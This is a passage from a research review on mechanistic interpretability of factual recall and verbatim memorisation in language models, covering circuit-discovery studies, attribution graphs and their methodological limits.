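Models also memorise whole passages. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) studied this in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts from its training data, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 4,047 of them. They then shortened each opening until the model no longer followed the original text.

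This gave them two tasks. In the first, the model has to begin the memorised text. For example, after an opening that describes a South Korean fencer, the original continues with a full stop, but the model gives a higher probability to "who". In the second, the model has received the next word of the original and has to continue the memorised text from there. For each task, they used EAP-IG, the gradient-based search, to find the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness.

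The smallest circuit for starting had 141 edges, or 0.43% of the model. For continuing, 14 edges were enough. The researchers themselves doubted that so few edges could be the complete mechanism, and further tests gave them good reason:

- Inserting counterfactual activations into the starting circuit also stopped the model from continuing memorised text. Its accuracy on the next memorised word fell from 97% to about 12%. The 14-edge circuit transferred poorly in the other direction, with a faithfulness of 0.41.
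- Both circuits could disrupt memorised text from other sources. On web pages, for example, accuracy fell from 90% to about 5%. But using the circuits to bring memorised text back raised accuracy to less than 24% on any of the new sources, where the intact model scored 78–90%.
- With zeros or averages in place of the matched counterfactuals, the circuits largely stopped working.

Disrupting a prediction is much easier than producing it, so the first kind of transfer is weak evidence that these edges store or retrieve the text. The counterfactuals for the starting task are sentences the model hasn't memorised but that lead to the same next token, such as one about a South Korean sprinter that ends with a full stop. The search could therefore have found components that choose between a full stop and "who", whether or not the text is memorised.

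Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger circuit starts the recitation, while the text is spread across the model. Their results are compatible with this but don't show where the text is stored.

### How factual circuits form during training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed factual circuits through the training of OLMo-7B. They compared 40 snapshots with the fully trained model, using 160 facts, such as the city where a company is headquartered or the director of a film. To limit the computation, they used information flow routes, a method that starts at the predicted token and traces the largest contributions back through the model. This method needs no counterfactual prompts, but it doesn't show what happens when researchers remove a component.

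Components were sorted by how widely they contributed. General heads were active across the whole sentence, relation-specific heads were active on the answers to one type of question, and answer-specific heads were active only on the answers to particular facts.

| Active attention heads, out of 1,024 | First snapshot | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-specific | 8 | 78 |
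| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The model therefore began with mostly general heads and added specialised ones later. General heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time, compared with 48% for answer-specific heads. The last snapshot before the final model shared about a fifth of its answer-specific heads with the final model, but training had gone from 838 billion tokens to about 2.7 trillion between the two.

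The MLP layers looked much more stable, and all 32 contributed to the answers. But the method partly explains this, as Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge. They used a stricter threshold for MLP layers than for heads, and each whole MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, which could change roles without the layer appearing to change.

The model first reached 80% accuracy on facts about places and other common categories after about 100 billion tokens, and on facts whose answer was a person's name after about 290 billion. The subjects and answers in the first group appeared about 46 times as often in the training data, so frequency could explain the gap without any difference in mechanism.

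### The facts in these studies

The studies vary more in their models than in their datasets. Three of them draw on CounterFact, so their agreement doesn't show that a result holds for other kinds of fact.

| Study | Material | How the researchers selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 14 types of knowledge, including word patterns and stereotypes | Right answer in the model's top ten, for the search examples |
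| Hochman and colleagues | 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model | Model predicts the right one-token answer |
| Hase and colleagues | 652 CounterFact facts | GPT-J completes them correctly |
| *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* | 100 CounterFact facts | Model predicts the right answer |
| Lasy and colleagues | 4,047 Wikipedia excerpts | Model reproduces 50 tokens exactly |
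| Hakimi and colleagues | 160 facts | Final model gives the right first token a probability above 75% |

The factual prompts are short templates that name one subject and leave one attribute for the model to fill in. The answers are usually a single token, or the researchers score only the first token. The memorisation study uses longer passages, but its circuits are also measured by the next token.

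The researchers also mostly keep only the facts that the model recalls correctly. This makes sense for finding where a fact comes from, since there is nothing to trace if the model hasn't learned it. But it selects facts that the model recalls reliably, which probably tend to be the ones that appeared often in training. A fact that appeared only a few times might have fewer alternative paths or depend on different layers, and these samples would rarely include it.

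## What happens when the factual question is a natural one?

Most studies of factual recall use short prompts that contain nothing to contradict the answer. In ordinary use, someone might paste in an outdated article, phrase the question in an unusual way, or use a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Any of these can change the answer even though the weights that store the fact stay the same.

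### When the prompt contradicts memory

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether models copy or recall, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". They built 10,000 of these prompts from CounterFact, using only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. With the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the copied answer above the recalled one on 96% of prompts, and Pythia 6.9B did so on about 70%. These aren't necessarily mistakes, since "Redefine" can be read as an instruction to use the new claim.

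The researchers converted each head's output at the last token into scores for the two answers. In GPT-2 small, the heads that most favoured the copied answer included 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers in the IOI circuit. The two heads that most favoured the factual answer were 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers. So heads that Wang and colleagues found using sentences about Mary and John also affect whether the model states a real fact.

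However, the negative heads don't seem to recall anything. They attend to "Google" and lower its logit, just as they lower the logit of "Mary" in IOI. If "Google" has a logit of 15 and "Apple" has 14, lowering "Google" by 1.5 puts "Apple" ahead without changing the logit of "Apple". Ablating both heads cut the share of prompts on which the fact won from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share to about 50%, and a similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B also gave about 50%. This is a large effect for a small intervention, but it shows control over copying more than over recall.

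In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran a similar contest in 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the country's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because small models often had nothing to recall. For example, no GPT-2 model could name the author of any book in the dataset, even without a false statement in the prompt.

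The wording of the question had a large effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. When the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" instead, the model preferred the memorised capital in 71% of cases, and adding "Of course" before this raised the figure to 95%. The false statement was the same for all three wordings. The gap between the best and worst wording was at most 16 points in GPT-2 models but exceeded 80 points in at least one model from each of the other families.

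Pythia 2.8B preferred the false capital in 41% of cases when the false statement came directly before the question, and in 93% when 128 tokens about plant biology separated the two. If induction heads alone drove the copying, one would expect the statement to have most influence directly before the question. In many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same filler reduced the preference for the false capital.

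Fouilhé and colleagues also describe work from 2025 in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles after a slight change in the conflict. A circuit found with one wording could therefore mislead researchers about what its heads do with another. All 31 models received text without their usual chat formatting, so the percentages may not carry over to chatbots in normal use.

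### Facts that a model stores but can't retrieve

Circuit studies mostly exclude facts that the model gets wrong, so they can't show whether it lacks those facts or fails to retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to distinguish the two. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the original article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions without the article. Two were in the fact's original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two were in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

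GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Recall was worse for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

The definitions probably create part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of facts and know 66% ($0.9^4$), even with no difference between storage and retrieval. At 80%, the figures would be 96% and 41%, so the gap would be wider for harder facts. In practice, results on related questions are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

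Other evidence also suggests that retrieval is a separate problem. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple choice. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could verify a fact before they could produce it. After further training on a new answer, the models produced the new one but still confirmed the old one as well. A circuit for producing a fact may therefore not explain how the model recognises it.

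Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, studied what makes retrieval fail in a small model. They fine-tuned Pythia 410M on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the facts they tested, but for none when the prompt was "- Capital of X:". A second copy was trained on the same facts in the same way, but only after training on other facts in five formats. It got 97.7% right with the "- Capital of X:" prompt, although neither copy had been trained on that format.

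The researchers then took the first copy's hidden state just before the answer in the working prompt and inserted it into the failing one. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%, and it reached 91% when they instead added a single direction they had derived from birth years, a different type of fact. In this model, the state at the last token therefore acts as a reusable switch for retrieval that is not tied to any particular capital.

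Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the article's wording with more natural ones and found no significant effect of phrasing. Their models were much larger and had presumably seen facts in many formats, as the second copy of Pythia had. Their questions also contained no false statement to compete with memory. The three results are therefore compatible, but they show that the effect of wording can range from large to very small depending on the setting.

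### Reasoning before the answer

In models designed to reason before they answer, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly. This is surprising because the questions don't need several logical steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The table gives the share of correct answers when the model answers each question once.

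| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler in place of reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Filler gave most of the benefit on a single attempt. It fell further short on the main measure, whether at least one of up to 100 sampled answers is right. A single "Let me think" helped less than repeating it, so the extra computation matters, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens.

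The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers listed the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could after listing the earlier ones.

Gekhman and colleagues found that on SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. The difference was smaller when they compared attempts at the same question, so part of it reflects how hard the questions were.

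A circuit describes one forward pass, which produces one token. A model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning runs 300 passes before it starts its answer, and each token becomes input to the later passes. In the Nepal example, the pass that produces the answer reads a list of kings that wasn't in the question. If the reasoning has already named the right king, that pass may only need to copy the name. Its circuit could then consist largely of copying heads, while the recall happened hundreds of tokens earlier.

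An explanation would need to trace every pass and show how the passes affect one another. The filler results suggest that this includes computation at positions whose words contain no information about the question. Models also usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can lead to different reasoning each time.

### How attribution graphs work

Even when a model answers in a single pass, finding a task-level circuit requires hundreds of matched versions of the question, and natural questions rarely have that many. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method that traces one prompt at a time. It produces an attribution graph, which maps how interpretable features influence one another and the answer.

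They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive on any given token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})\qquad \hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

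Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the feature activations and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many active features.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement model matched the original's top prediction on 50% of prompts. The researchers made this test fairly hard by choosing tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

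To study one prompt more exactly, they build a local replacement model. It keeps the original run's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and adds "error nodes" that supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. These changes guarantee that its predictions on this prompt match the original model's exactly, so the match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

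With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all direct routes between them. To take invented numbers, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 4 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a feature for saying a capital, 1 directly from "Dallas" and −1 from an error node, for a total of 7. Researchers can trace the first three contributions further back, but not the fourth, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

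The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

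The model could have recalled Texas first and then its capital, or memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group together activate features that promote "Austin". The direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates at the same time.

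The researchers tested the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. They pushed one group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and observed the others:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital but hardly affected "Texas".
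- Suppressing the features for saying a capital led the model to continue with something other than a capital.

They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that led through "California" to "Sacramento". When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state to choose the capital. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also worked, but required a stronger intervention.

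Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. The procedure holds features fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also describes circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and influence whether the model answers a question or says it doesn't know. When these circuits misfire, the model can invent an answer. A complete account of factual recall on natural questions therefore has to include what determines whether the model answers, which most prompts with a single blank don't test.

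### What the graphs leave out

The method's biggest gap is that it fixes the attention patterns, so a graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended there. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "National" seems to have almost no influence, and they suspect that its main role is to direct attention. The same omission would be serious for IOI, where the answer depends on where the name movers attend.

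The graphs also don't solve the problem that Nanda and colleagues ran into when they tried to explain factual lookup neuron by neuron. The transcoder replaces the MLP layers, where much of that lookup happens. It can show that "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which a map of whole layers can't, but it doesn't show how Haiku's own neurons make the connection.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published sample is biased because it includes only successes, and that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. So the Dallas result shows that Haiku can recall a fact in two steps within one forward pass, but not how often it does.

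### The same prompt in another model

Franco and colleagues traced almost the same prompt in Gemma-2 2B with ACC++, which finds the signals behind each head's attention. In their trace, MLP layer 17 adds a signal at the last token, "is". This signal causes head 18.5 to attend to "Dallas" and look for information that a language model labelled as geographic associations. The head moves "Austin" to the last token, and two later MLP layers and another head reinforce it.

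Unlike the Haiku graph, the trace identifies specific heads and shows why they attend where they do. But the researchers' account of the trace includes no step for Texas. Gemma may go straight from Dallas to Austin, or its MLP layers may use Texas at the position of "Dallas" before head 18.5 reads from that position. ACC++ can't distinguish these possibilities because its traces stop at MLP layers. The labels are also less reliable for Gemma than for GPT-2 small. On IOI prompts, 31% of Gemma's signals passed the test against chance, about half the share in GPT-2 small.

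The two accounts describe different models, so they don't contradict each other. Running both methods on one model would show whether they agree. Some researchers have also traced circuits through a model's own MLP neurons, which doesn't require a replacement model.

### Query circuits

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, also trace single prompts inside the original model, but they search for important edges between whole heads and MLP layers. Their tasks include IOI, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions from ARC Challenge and from nine subjects in MMLU, a test of general and specialist knowledge. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for most tasks. One MMLU question asks what is true of a type Ia supernova (the answer is that it occurs in binary systems). The counterfactual keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

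The usual faithfulness score behaves badly on single questions, so they cap it and penalise overshooting as much as undershooting:

$$\text{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q))-L(C(q))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}\right|,\,1\right)$$

$L$ measures how strongly the model $M$ or the circuit $C$ prefers the right option, $q$ is the question and $q'$ is the counterfactual. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 with the question and −0.16 without it, while a circuit scored 0.10. These scores give an ordinary faithfulness of about 2.2, which is hard to interpret, and an NDF of 0. However, the cap doesn't solve the problem of a denominator close to zero.

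Searching with EAP-IG on a single question worked poorly. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found using a paraphrase sometimes explained the original question better than the question's own circuit did. So they asked GPT-4o for nine paraphrases, scored the edges on all ten versions, built ten circuits and kept the one with the highest NDF on the original question.

For MMLU, this gave an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges. Searching on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the total, to match that. Averaging the edge scores across paraphrases didn't help. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 5,000 edges gave an average NDF of about 0.4.

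Picking the best of ten circuits by score and then reporting that same score inflates the result, and a single question leaves no other prompts for a fair test. Luck can't explain all of the score, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits became very large. Higher-scoring circuits were also more useful in a separate test on gender bias in GPT-2 small. Removing gender-related features found in the best circuit for a prompt reduced bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

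It is less clear how much these circuits show about knowledge. The model only has to choose a letter, and models can often recognise a fact they can't produce. The options alone can also strongly influence its choice. On one of the marketing questions, the model preferred the right option more without the question (0.39) than with it (0.17). The circuits show which components matter for a choice, but not what information passes between them without a separate analysis of features.

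### What an account of one prompt is worth

| | Attribution graphs | ACC++ | Query circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method traces | Features in a replacement model | Signals between heads and MLP layers | Edges between heads and MLP layers |
| Explains why a head attends somewhere | No | Yes | No |
| Explains what MLP layers compute | Partly, as links between features | No | No |
| Needs a counterfactual prompt | No | No | Yes |

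Unlike task-level circuit analysis, these methods can handle questions that don't fit a template, and they don't average away differences between prompts. Attribution graphs can also show an intermediate idea such as "Texas", which a list of heads and layers would not.

The drawback is that researchers lose the main check on a task-level circuit, which is whether it works on new prompts of the same kind. The match between the Dallas and Oakland graphs is encouraging, but both prompts use the same wording. Testing whether the two-step route is general would require prompts with many cities and wordings, including some that Haiku gets wrong.

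Circuits from different questions are also hard to compare, because low edge overlap alone doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. Even for IOI, the query circuits for single prompts overlapped with the circuit for the whole task by only about 0.3 on average.
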